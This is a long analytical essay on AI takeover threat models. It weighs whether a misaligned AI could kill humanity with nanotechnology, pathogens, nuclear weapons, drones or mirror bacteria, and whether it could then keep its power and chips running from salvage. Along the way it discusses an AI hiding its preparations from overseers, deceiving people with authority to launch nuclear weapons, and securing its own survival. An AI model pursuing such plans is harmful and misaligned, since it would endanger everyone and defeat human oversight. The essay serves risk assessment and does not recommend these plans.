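Proponents can reply that a computer is a good first product for a molecular factory because it consists of a few kinds of tiny parts, repeated an enormous number of times. Rintamaki lists Drexler's estimates, which include logic gates that switch in about a ten-billionth of a second and computers that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Today's AI chips perform one or two trillion simple arithmetic operations per second per watt. Instructions and arithmetic operations are not quite the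 same, but Drexler's computer would be thousands of times more efficient. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Drexler based his design on sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics, so a better design may exist.

Data storage would take very little room. The supplement quotes a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information. At that density, an AI model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each would need 1.6 × 10¹⁵ atoms. That many carbon atoms weigh about 32 billionths of a gram.

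Nobody has built any part of such a computer. Drexler's gates would each give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so his computer would have to work almost without erasing anything, which no commercial computer does. An AI could settle for something much cruder, but it would still have to get the new computers working before the old ones failed. It could test them for as long as it liked before the attack, but if it waited until afterwards, it would have to get them working while the power grid decayed.

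### Elements that air and water lack

Closure is the share of a manufacturing system's parts, materials and energy that the system can supply itself. A passage included in Freitas and Merkle uses a chip plant as an example of poor closure, because the plant makes chips but cannot make another chip plant. According to the passage, a practical assembler must be made of materials it can handle itself.

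A machine that gets its materials from air and water can get carbon for diamond, but no copper for wires, no iron for transformer cores and no silicon for ordinary chips. The only tools so far known to place carbon in the way Cowie and colleagues describe also contain rarer elements. Each tool has one atom of germanium and one of iodine, and delivers two atoms of carbon. Germanium atoms are about six times as heavy as carbon atoms, and iodine atoms more than ten times. If every tool worked only once, as in the experiments, placing a gram of carbon would use up three grams of germanium and more than five grams of iodine. A million tonnes of machinery would then require three million tonnes of germanium, thousands of times more than people produce in a year.

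An obvious reply is to reuse the tools. The germanium stays in the spent tool, so a factory that could reload its tools with carbon would need very little germanium. Biostasis lists reloading among the next things for researchers to demonstrate. Carbon can also replace many metals, since some forms conduct electricity and others are very strong. Everything else could come from ordinary rock, which is more than a quarter silicon by weight and contains plenty of iron and aluminium. Molecular machines can handle minerals too. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes how proteins help guide calcium and phosphorus into the hard crystal of bone.

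Given these replies, missing elements seem unlikely to stop a capable AI for good. But the AI would need many more kinds of machine to break up rock, separate the elements and carry them to where they are needed. A replicator designed to get its materials from air would have none of these abilities, though it would not need them to kill people.

### Getting small machines to build large things

A swarm of nanomachines can kill without any organisation, but building a power station requires each machine to have instructions for what to make and where to put it. The parts also have to be accurate enough to fit together.

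Accuracy is the easiest of these to quantify. Cowie and colleagues built two four-carbon chains side by side by placing four carbon pairs, one after another. Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives a 70 per cent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. Rintamaki estimates that the robot arm in *Nanosystems* contains 4 million atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 2 million steps, and a factory could make no more than about one error in 3 million steps if it were to have even a 50 per cent chance of building a perfect arm. The lowest of Cowie and colleagues' four error rates is one in 37. Blue and colleagues had no failures in 163 attempts to remove silicon, but that is only enough attempts to show that the true error rate is probably below 2 per cent.

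One reply is that a smaller arm could be built with a higher error rate. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a later attempt to design such an arm atom by atom arrived at a design with only 2,596 atoms. Building it would take about 1,300 steps, so an error rate of one in 1,900 would give an even chance of success. A factory can also inspect its work and fix mistakes. Blue and colleagues did a simple version of this once, when they used a second operation to remove a stray silicon atom that the first had left on the surface. And many products would work with a few atoms out of place.

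Living things give the best reason to think that small machines can build large structures. A tree assembles itself from trillions of cells, with no central controller, and takes most of its solid material from the air. The power plants that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would assemble themselves in a similar way. But a seed holds the plan for only one kind of tree, and evolution refined that plan over millions of years. An economy needs plans for thousands of different products, and an AI would have to design each one and then get the swarm to build it.

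Drexler's factory avoids most of this problem by fixing its machines in place and passing parts from one to the next, so nothing has to navigate and no machine has to make everything. Freitas and Merkle add that the factory's specialised devices could together make all of its components, and so enlarge it indefinitely. But someone or something still has to build the first factory, and a swarm of replicators designed only to kill could not.

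### The first machine

An AI would have to develop its first nanotechnology without the help of nanotechnology, in laboratories that people or robots run, using instruments and chemicals from human industry. This applies to both weapons and factories, but a factory requires far more inventions, and they all have to work together.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fairly short testing phase because they regard the engineering as mostly a cognitive challenge, which an AI can solve by thinking. They say a superintelligence would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it would have more than a year of thinking time during a one-hour experiment.

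CBN's work offers some evidence that good theory can reduce the number of experiments needed. Blue and colleagues' first tool for removing silicon often left its own carbon behind instead of removing the silicon. They reasoned that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would strengthen a key bond and prevent this. They made that change and also shortened the tool's legs, and the new version removed silicon every time.

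There is also evidence on the other side. Before placing carbon, Cowie and colleagues needed to know whether pulling the tool away would break the carbon's bond with the tool or its bond with the chip. A simple calculation put the strengths of the two bonds within about 1 per cent of each other, with the bond to the tool slightly stronger, which would leave the carbon on the tool. In the laboratory, the carbon nearly always stayed on the chip. A more detailed simulation reproduces the right result, so an AI that could run much better simulations might have predicted it. But even that AI would want to check, because an error of 1 per cent in a bond's strength could mean that the tool doesn't work.

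Progress at human speed has been slow. According to a short biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of CBN's scientists joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, and the company progressed from theory to experimental demonstration in 2026, eighteen years later. An AI could greatly shorten this by thinking faster and running many experiments in parallel. It could not make a microscope cool down faster or a cell culture grow in a minute, and it would need access to many laboratories without alarming the people in them. People who expect nanotechnology soon after superintelligence and people who do not probably disagree mainly about how many experiments the AI would need, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

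Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the answer. They say humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if such technology were impossible, and the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing.

### Which ability is further away?

Nobody has shown that molecular nanotechnology can kill people or run an economy, but running an economy is clearly further away. A weapon needs only one design that multiplies, spreads and does harm, and it can still work if many copies fail. Pathogens already do all of this, though they are made of ordinary proteins and nucleic acids. Running an economy would require a system that can build any machine from a plan, using air and rock, and nothing in nature or in any laboratory does that.

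Phoenix and Drexler's argument complicates this order a little. If free-living replicators are as difficult to build as they say, an AI might get a working factory first and use it to make other kinds of weapons. It could then both kill and manufacture, but the factory would run on chemicals from human-run plants and stop when the deliveries stopped. To replace human industry, the AI would still have to make its factory able to mine and refine its own materials and generate its own power.

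An AI that attacked before its nanotechnology could run an economy would be in much the same position as one that had used a pathogen. Most people would be dead, and the AI would still need a way to replace their industry.

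## What could pathogens, nuclear weapons or drones destroy, and what would they leave undone?

According to premise 5, every weapon other than nanotechnology leaves an AI without the capacity to replace human industry. Read literally, this is true of any weapon, because weapons don't build anything. But weapons differ in how many of the world's existing factories and power stations they leave standing. An AI with working power stations would need much less replacement capacity at first than one whose power stations had been destroyed.

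The table therefore gives each weapon two scores, one for how many people it could reach and how soon, and one for what it would do to the power, chips and transport that the AI would want afterwards. The scores are rough judgements. The last row covers mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life.

| Weapon | People it could reach | Speed | Effect on power, chips and transport |
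|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and other conventional weapons | As many as the supply of weapons allows | Years or decades for billions of people | Slight for drones, heavy for bombing |
| Nuclear weapons | Possibly billions, but not everyone | Hours for the explosions, months or years for cold and hunger | Severe damage in and around cities |
| Pathogens | Most people, except isolated groups | Weeks to years | No direct damage, but few workers left |
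| Heat-trapping gases | Eventually everyone | Years at least | Little at first, then growing strain from heat |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown, perhaps nearly everyone | Unknown | No direct damage, but possible ruin of farms and forests |

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, has studied three of these threats in detail. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes how they went about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

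The three researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not estimate the probability of extinction, because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

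RAND counted an attack as a success only if it killed every human. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attack that spared 10,000 people would have failed by that standard. But it might be enough for an AI that only wanted to end organised resistance. A weapon that RAND finds could not cause extinction might therefore still kill nearly everyone.

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies and publicises threats of this kind, published a critical reply. It objected, among other things, that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would keep to these three methods. The objection is fair, because showing that particular weapons fall short does not show that every weapon would. Vermeer's article mentions nanotechnology only as something that other people expect a superintelligence to use.

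### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads in total. If they were spread evenly over the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land, each would have to cover about 12,500 square kilometres, an area larger than Jamaica. Fallout would reach many people the explosions missed, and so would nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

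Vermeer reports that even if an AI launched every warhead, some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The RAND team also looked at how an AI might cause a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, lists three ways: a government might give AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who have authority to launch, or an AI might gain control of the systems without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by any of them.

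The Observatory replies that RAND takes the second and third of these seriously as risks of nuclear war. RAND excludes them as extinction risks only because its team thinks a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. This is correct, and it makes the finding much less reassuring than it first sounds. A war that killed several billion people would give an AI most of what it could want from a weapon, if it wanted only to kill.

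The greater difficulty for the AI is that nuclear weapons would also damage the industry it needs, because the people who could resist it live next to that industry. Cities contain ports, rail junctions, repair depots and the control rooms of power grids, and a nuclear explosion also gives off an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The AI could avoid targeting certain data centres, but it could not choose the targets of governments that fired back. An AI without workers would want solar panels because they need no fuel deliveries, but smoke thick enough to cause a nuclear winter would cut their output just when other power stations were failing.

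An AI could limit the damage by using fewer weapons, but this would leave more people alive, with working governments and good reason to look for whoever started the war. An AI using nuclear weapons would thus have to choose between killing humanity and being able to replace human industry. The sceptical post *One does not simply replace the humans* seems right to rule out nuclear war for an AI that still depends on human industry.

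### Pathogens

Even the worst pandemic imaginable would leave electrical transformers, power lines, trucks and chip factories physically intact, although many would soon stop working without people to run them. Disease is therefore the most convenient of the familiar weapons for an AI that wants to take over human industry.

A pathogen would leave survivors. Vermeer points out that one that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. That example also assumes that everybody catches the disease. If one person in a hundred never caught it, about 80 million people would survive, however lethal it was. They could include several functioning governments, so this would not be a near-total kill.

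The RAND team thought that a pathogen attack could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. They saw the main obstacle as communities cutting themselves off once they understood what was happening. Several Pacific island nations kept Covid-19 out for about two years by closing their borders, and people would have far stronger reasons to isolate themselves from a disease that killed almost everyone who caught it.

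To cause extinction, an AI would have to find these surviving communities and kill them by some other means. RAND says this would take either human helpers or general-purpose robots. The helpers would be dying, and "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down", according to the study as quoted in The Sociable. The RAND team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but would not rule it out.

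Some sceptics doubt that AI adds much to the danger from biological weapons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the opinions of optimists and pessimists about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It includes the sceptical argument that language models offer little beyond ordinary sources of information, that developing such a weapon takes practical expertise an AI cannot supply, and that even capable groups avoid these weapons because they could not protect themselves and because international agreements ban them.

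The first two points are about language models that help people, so they apply less to a much more capable AI that could direct laboratory work itself. The point about self-protection applies differently to an AI, which cannot fall ill. But the people who keep it running can, and an AI that depended on them would destroy its own support by releasing a pathogen.

People also have time to prepare. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), another RAND study, from August 2026, describes biological weapons made with AI as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk. The study sets out nine strategies against the actors who might use AI this way. Its optimistic conclusion depends on governments, scientists, health services and technology companies developing the safeguards. Measures that stop a disease early would protect people whether a terrorist or an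 AI had released it.

### Heat-trapping gases

RAND's most convincing route to extinction, heating the planet with industrial gases, is much slower than the others. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would still leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles.

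The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role is unclear. An AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale, hide its purpose and effects, and intend extinction from the start, since nobody could do this by accident.

Warming the planet with manufactured gases is a weak counterexample to the claim that only molecular nanotechnology could both kill humanity and replace human industry. Warming takes far longer than the days or weeks allowed for a near-total kill, so people would have time to find the factories and shut them down or bomb them. If people ran the factories, a very large number of them would have to cooperate or fail to notice the plan. If machines ran them, the AI would already control a large automated industry, and it would be this industry, rather than the gas, that let the AI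 replace human industry.

### Drones

Unlike the other weapons, armed drones can attack people and leave nearby equipment alone. Their limitation is the number needed. If each drone killed ten people before it failed or somebody shot it down, reaching eight billion people would take 800 million drones, and factories that made ten million a year would need 80 years to build them. The drones would also need batteries, spare parts and places to recharge, as well as trucks and ships to carry them and their supplies around the world.

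People currently do most of that work, and they would stop once the drones turned on them. Other conventional weapons have the same supply problem. Bombs and shells also wreck buildings, which makes them worse than drones for an AI that wants to use the buildings.

Drone factories, unlike warheads and germs, could help replace human industry, because a plant that makes motors, batteries and cameras for drones could make the same parts for repair robots. An AI with enough automated factories to build 800 million drones would already be a long way towards replacing human industry. The drones themselves would add only the ability to kill, and the same might be true of drones made by a molecular factory.

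### Mirror bacteria

Each of the weapons above either misses too many people or takes too long, and some of them wreck what the AI needs. Mirror bacteria are harder to dismiss because they would not damage machines, and they could spread through the environment as well as from person to person, so they might reach even the isolated communities that would escape an ordinary pandemic.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each molecule.

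*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) warns about bacteria whose molecules would all be mirror images of the usual ones. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice such bacteria. The organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also have no effect on them. According to the accompanying technical report, which McCarty and Moorhouse describe in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, these bacteria could spread quickly across the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable species of plants and animals to extinction.

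The warning carries more weight because the 38 scientists who signed the article include two Nobel laureates and people who once worked towards the technology they now oppose. Katarzyna Adamala, the article's first author, used to work towards mirror cells, and two signatories write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years on such work.

At the present rate of progress, nobody could make mirror bacteria soon. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, said in *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) that the capability was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper by Glickstein (2026), gives a range of ten to thirty years. These estimates are for human researchers, and AI might shorten the time needed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists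 AI and synthetic biology among the fields whose progress is bringing mirror life closer.

According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios get past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. The article also reports that the World Health Organization thinks the technology is at least about ten years off. British scientific advisers raised a doubt about the danger itself, because the reversed structure that might help a bacterium evade immunity might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

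The Straits Times notes that a mirror bacterium would also start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. The scientists who gave the warning accept this but still think a sufficiently robust one might thrive. Nobody can safely test this, because the test would require making the organism.

This is why recent proposals concentrate on prevention. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy in which RAND argues that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards and there are few reliable early warning signs. RAND calls for co-operation with China and other scientific powers, and rejects secrecy as unworkable and destabilising. Few people want to ban all research on mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs, but RAND's *Mirror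 life research trajectories* says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that almost everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

If the worst fears about mirror bacteria are correct, an AI that released them might eventually kill nearly everyone, but it would be no more able to make a chip than before. Nobody expects mirror bacteria to produce anything an AI could use, though organisms designed to manufacture things are a different proposal. The AI also could not call the bacteria back, and it would have only a poor idea of how quickly they would act. If they spread slowly, people would have years to recognise the attack and respond.

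The damage mirror bacteria could do to living things would matter more to some AIs than to others. An AI that ran on solar panels and minerals could manage without forests. One that planned to keep a few thousand people as workers would have to feed them, and the bacteria might kill both the workers and their crops. An AI that hoped to use ordinary organisms in its industry would put that industry at risk by releasing the bacteria. So mirror bacteria, the weapon that comes closest to reaching everyone, best suit an AI that can already do without people and perhaps without the rest of the biosphere.

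### Several weapons at once

The RAND team thought that a capable adversary might well combine several weapons, since no single weapon would then have to kill everyone. In their example, an engineered pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons struck the population centres that survived it. They also thought that humanity might die out even after an attack that left a viable population, because the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

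*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a combined attack in three steps, taken from a fictional scenario: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity becomes extinct. Stopping there is reasonable for a model of the risk to people, but the argument about nanotechnology starts from what would happen to the AI next.

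Combining weapons helps an AI kill people, but no combination can leave it with more industry than there was at the start. If it follows a pandemic with nuclear strikes, it destroys some of the industry the pandemic had spared. If it uses drones to hunt for survivors, it needs to keep factories and supply lines running after most of the workers have died.

### Dealing with survivors later

After working through its scenarios, the RAND team listed four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction. Scientific American and The Sociable give the same list in slightly different words:

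- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI missing any one of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps without meaning to.

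The last item is a modest form of replacement capacity, which RAND includes for its role in the killing rather than for what the AI would do afterwards. Society would collapse long before the last communities were gone, so the AI would have to work without people to finish killing them. Killing everyone with these weapons would therefore require at least some replacement capacity, but killing nearly everyone would not.

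Whether a near-total kill is enough depends on which side recovers first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the preservation of "recovery capacity" among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be. If 800,000 people survived in small groups, with no army and little communication, they would hardly threaten an AI that could generate its own power and repair its own machines. It could look for them over ten years or ignore them. An AI that could not do these things would have a limited time before its hardware failed, and people who can farm and fish might outlast it. *Why They Disagree* records a sceptical argument of this kind, in which superintelligence arrives before AI can maintain itself, civilisation collapses, the AI dies out and some humans live on.

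The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this approach to the problem starts in the wrong place. Its main reply to RAND is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. An AI might also win people over with persuasive stories, or steal money and hire them. Once it had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it still wanted to.

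This is a strong objection to RAND's conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard, because an AI in control would not have to hide and could have people build whatever it lacked. The example is weaker. The bombing came on the fifth day of a full invasion, so the surrender took far more force than the number of deaths in one city suggests. Germany also had soldiers and officials to occupy the country, and Dutch workers kept its power stations and railways running. An AI with no robots would likewise have to rule through people and keep most of them alive until it had machines that could do their work.

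## What would stop working after humans died, and could an AI rebuild from salvage?

An AI that released a pathogen before it could replace human industry would be left with that industry almost undamaged, but with nobody to run it. If everyone died within a few days and every power station, data centre and chip factory survived, how long the AI lasted would depend on which machines failed first and whether it could repair them.

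No country has tested how long its power grid would run unattended, so most of the durations below are rough estimates based on past blackouts and on how much attention particular machines need. They are good enough to put the failures in order.

### The first days: fuel, balancing and cooling

A power grid must always produce almost exactly as much electricity as its users draw. If supply falls short, the generators slow down, and those that slow too much disconnect to avoid damage, which reduces supply further. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but people handle the large ones. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down many power stations in Texas, and operators had to cut off millions of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. They later said the grid had come within five minutes of total collapse.

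Without people, the electricity supply would probably start to fall within hours. Coal plants need workers to keep the coal moving and clear away ash. Gas plants usually store little fuel on site, so they depend on wells and pipelines that other people run. A nuclear reactor can go 18 months or more between refuellings, but its safety systems normally shut it down if it loses its connection to the grid. Hydroelectric dams would probably last longest, because rivers supply their energy.

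Electricity demand would drop too, but not by enough to save the grid. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, and Henry Reich of the video series MinutePhysics point out that fridges and air conditioners would still be running. In their video, summarised in Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out If All Humans*, they expect the major grids to fail "relatively quickly" and power sources outside the grid to last longer.

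An AI that controlled the grid's software could improve on this by disconnecting the cities, where nobody would be left to use power, and keeping one dam running for one data centre. That might work for weeks or months. But software cannot lift a fallen tree off a power line or replace a worn turbine bearing, so eventually something would break that the AI could not fix remotely.

Backup generators would add little. National Geographic reports that the diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases have a 40 per cent failure rate and are usually designed to run for 24 hours or less. With nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil, most would stop within one or two days.

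If the cooling system lost power, AI chips that kept running would overheat within minutes. A large modern rack of them weighs about 1.4 tonnes and turns about 120 kilowatts of electricity into heat. Warming a kilogram of such equipment by one degree Celsius takes roughly 500 joules, so the whole rack would heat up by 50°C in about five minutes. In practice, the chips would shut down before the heat damaged them. But if all of an AI's computers shut down, it could not tell a robot to restart them. It would need at least one site that never lost power, or a robot with enough onboard computing to restart a site.

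### Months and years: spare parts and chips

If the AI had such a site, fans, pumps, filters and power supplies would wear out over the following months, and the stock of spares would shrink. Some parts, such as the largest transformers, are very hard to replace. They can last for decades, but a manufacturer with a full workforce often takes two years or more to deliver one.

Cotra compares this upkeep to a living body's constant self-repair. With hardware like today's, she writes, AI systems would need swarms of robots just to avoid powering down. They might also have to protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She also considers a case where AI systems have the skill to run everything but people have kept the physical work for themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build robots in time to maintain the grid,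 though she says they might find a creative solution.

The chips would fail later. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, gives a lifetime of about five to seven years for GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most AI systems. Others think GPUs could last for decades, and much of the argument about salvage depends on who is right.

| Time after the deaths | What would fail | Basis for the estimate |
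|---|---|---|
| Minutes after a loss of cooling | Racks of working AI chips | The heat calculation above |
| Hours to days | Coal plants, then most large grids | Need for constant staffing, past blackouts |
| One or two days | Diesel backup generators | National Geographic |
| Weeks to months | Dams running on automatic controls | Informed guesswork |
| Months to years | Fans, pumps, filters and power supplies | Ordinary maintenance needs |
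| Five to seven years, or perhaps decades | GPUs | AI Impacts for the lower figure, which critics dispute |
| About 30 years | Solar panels | Usual working life |

### Murder and suicide

AI Impacts gave these lifetimes in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a reply to the scene in *AGI Ruin* in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. TAI, or transformative artificial intelligence, is AI that changes the world on a very large scale. According to the post, both sides would lose if the scene took place in something like today's society, because the AI would have destroyed the system that supplied its electricity and replaced its chips.

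The post emphasises the supply chain for the most advanced GPUs, which is one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can carry out each step, and they are scattered around the world. Much of what they know exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but replies that the AI could not be confident without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people already have such hands and still find the skills hard to learn.

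The AI could test its skills beforehand, but according to the post, people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. This assumes that people would see such activity as a warning. A chip company that used AI to run its factories would be testing the AI's skills for it, and would be pleased if it did well. The AI would need to hide its tests only for skills that nobody would willingly let it practise.

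AI Impacts also considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the people who have the skills, but thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, chosen group. It also asks why an AI would care whether it survived. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. One without such goals might not care, but it would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. AI Impacts does not find this completely reassuring, because some humans commit murder-suicide.

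Readers of the post made two opposing objections. The first was that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would already have made itself independent of humans, since it would be unlikely to overlook such an obvious problem. This is plausible for the superintelligence in *AGI Ruin*, which has molecular nanotechnology, but less so for an AI with only a pathogen, because designing a disease and running an electricity grid are different skills.

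Another reader described an accident more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. In this scenario, a fairly weak AI acts out the part of a villain without thinking far ahead, and seizes enough computing and power to do terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it calls the people who do it, but they are dead. Depending on people would not deter an AI like this, because it would not have understood the dependence argument.

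### How many people does AI depend on?

Cotra's figure of tens of millions, from her conversation with Lee, is a guess, though Lee agrees with it. Nobody has done an actual count. Cotra suggests having someone do one by mapping the whole production system, including its machines and power plants.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people needed could fall. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might eventually be enough, working alongside millions of robots and picking things up and putting them down, as workers do in a nearly automatic factory. Lee doubts it, mainly because the work is spread over so many places. Miners, loggers and people who crawl under buildings to connect cables all work in different locations, and a robot that can do 99 per cent of a job still needs somebody nearby for the rest. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has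 to be there.

Both estimates are for a large AI population that keeps running much as it does now. An AI that had just killed everyone could manage with much less, because it would no longer have hundreds of millions of users to serve. It could switch off most of its copies and live on existing stocks. It would not need the mine in Chile until it had used up the copper already in buildings. The figure of tens of millions is therefore an estimate of what it would take to sustain today's industry, and a poor guide to how much an AI would need to survive its first ten years.

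### Could an AI learn to make chips by itself?

Chips are the hardest thing to replace, partly because making them takes so much tacit knowledge, or skill that experienced workers have not written down in a form others can follow. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

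Restarting a chip factory can be slow even when its staff are present. The Texas cold of February 2021 cut the power to Samsung's chip factory in Austin, which took more than a month to return to normal. An AI might have to restart a factory that had stood without power or clean air for years.

Cotra gives two replies. First, AI companies may train their systems on this tacit knowledge before any catastrophe, because automating the work would be profitable. Second, a generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

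The first reply works best for chip factories, where demand is enormous. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, pointed out that chips also depend on thousands of components made upstream, and that companies may have less incentive to automate their production. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work. If Cotra is right, the AI would gain the necessary skills because companies had already automated human industry.

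The second reply doesn't depend on earlier automation, but the AI would need time. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* doubted that any human skill would be beyond an AI that knew the skill had existed and had senses and hands at least as good as ours. That seems reasonable, but it assumes the AI has good hands and can keep them working. An AI that could read every maintenance log and share each lesson among all its copies might shorten Lee's decades to years, but it would have to run on old chips during that time.

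### The salvage reply

People who reject the dependence argument say an AI could salvage millions of GPUs and whole warehouses of other parts, and that it would not have to keep the grid running.

They illustrate this with a small example. In it, all humans have died, and one AI as clever as a brilliant human scientist runs on a chip attached to a solar panel and controls two simple robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and another panel, the AI can run a second copy of itself. If they build another robot from salvaged parts, the AI can do more physical work. If one robot breaks down, another can repair it. Eventually there are enough copies and robots to start making chips.

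This avoids the first few failures in the table, since an isolated solar panel has no grid to balance and needs no fuel. Rooftop panels would need rewiring, because installers usually set them up to shut down when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute people repairing the lines. A competent electrical engineer could do this with car batteries and ordinary parts.

Each chip would need only a modest amount of solar and battery equipment. A GPU and the electronics around it might draw one kilowatt. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and panels convert 20 per cent of it, supplying one kilowatt takes 25 square metres of panels. Running the GPU through twelve hours of darkness would take 12 kilowatt-hours, about a fifth of what a typical electric car's battery holds. People have installed more than 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels. Even if the AI could use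 only 1 per cent of them, and they averaged 15 per cent of their rated output, they would power about three million GPUs.

Some sceptics who expected the AI to fail within weeks have conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, although slowly and with difficulty. The remaining disagreement is whether it could do so before its chips and robots wore out.

### How long would salvaged chips last?

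The figure of five to seven years may be too pessimistic. Companies often replace GPUs because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so they can retire a chip long before it would fail. An AI that could not buy new chips would also treat the ones it had more carefully. It could keep out dust and run them slowly and at low temperatures, which slows most kinds of wear.

Some chips could also keep working long past the average lifetime. Suppose GPUs last six years on average and fail at random. After 20 years, about 3.6 per cent would still work. Out of ten million GPUs, that is about 360,000, enough to run many AI copies if each needs only a few. If the chips instead wore out at nearly the same age, far fewer would remain.

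Chips that are switched off age much more slowly. An AI with ten million GPUs could run 100,000 at a time and replace them from storage every six years. In principle the supply would last 600 years, but no chip would survive that long in a warehouse, and the batteries, capacitors and other parts around it might fail much sooner. If chips in dry storage lasted even 30 years, the AI would still have several times as long as AI Impacts suggests. Better software would also help. Cotra suggests that AI systems might at first make more copies of themselves by compressing themselves into smaller models that need less hardware, although such improvements would eventually run out.

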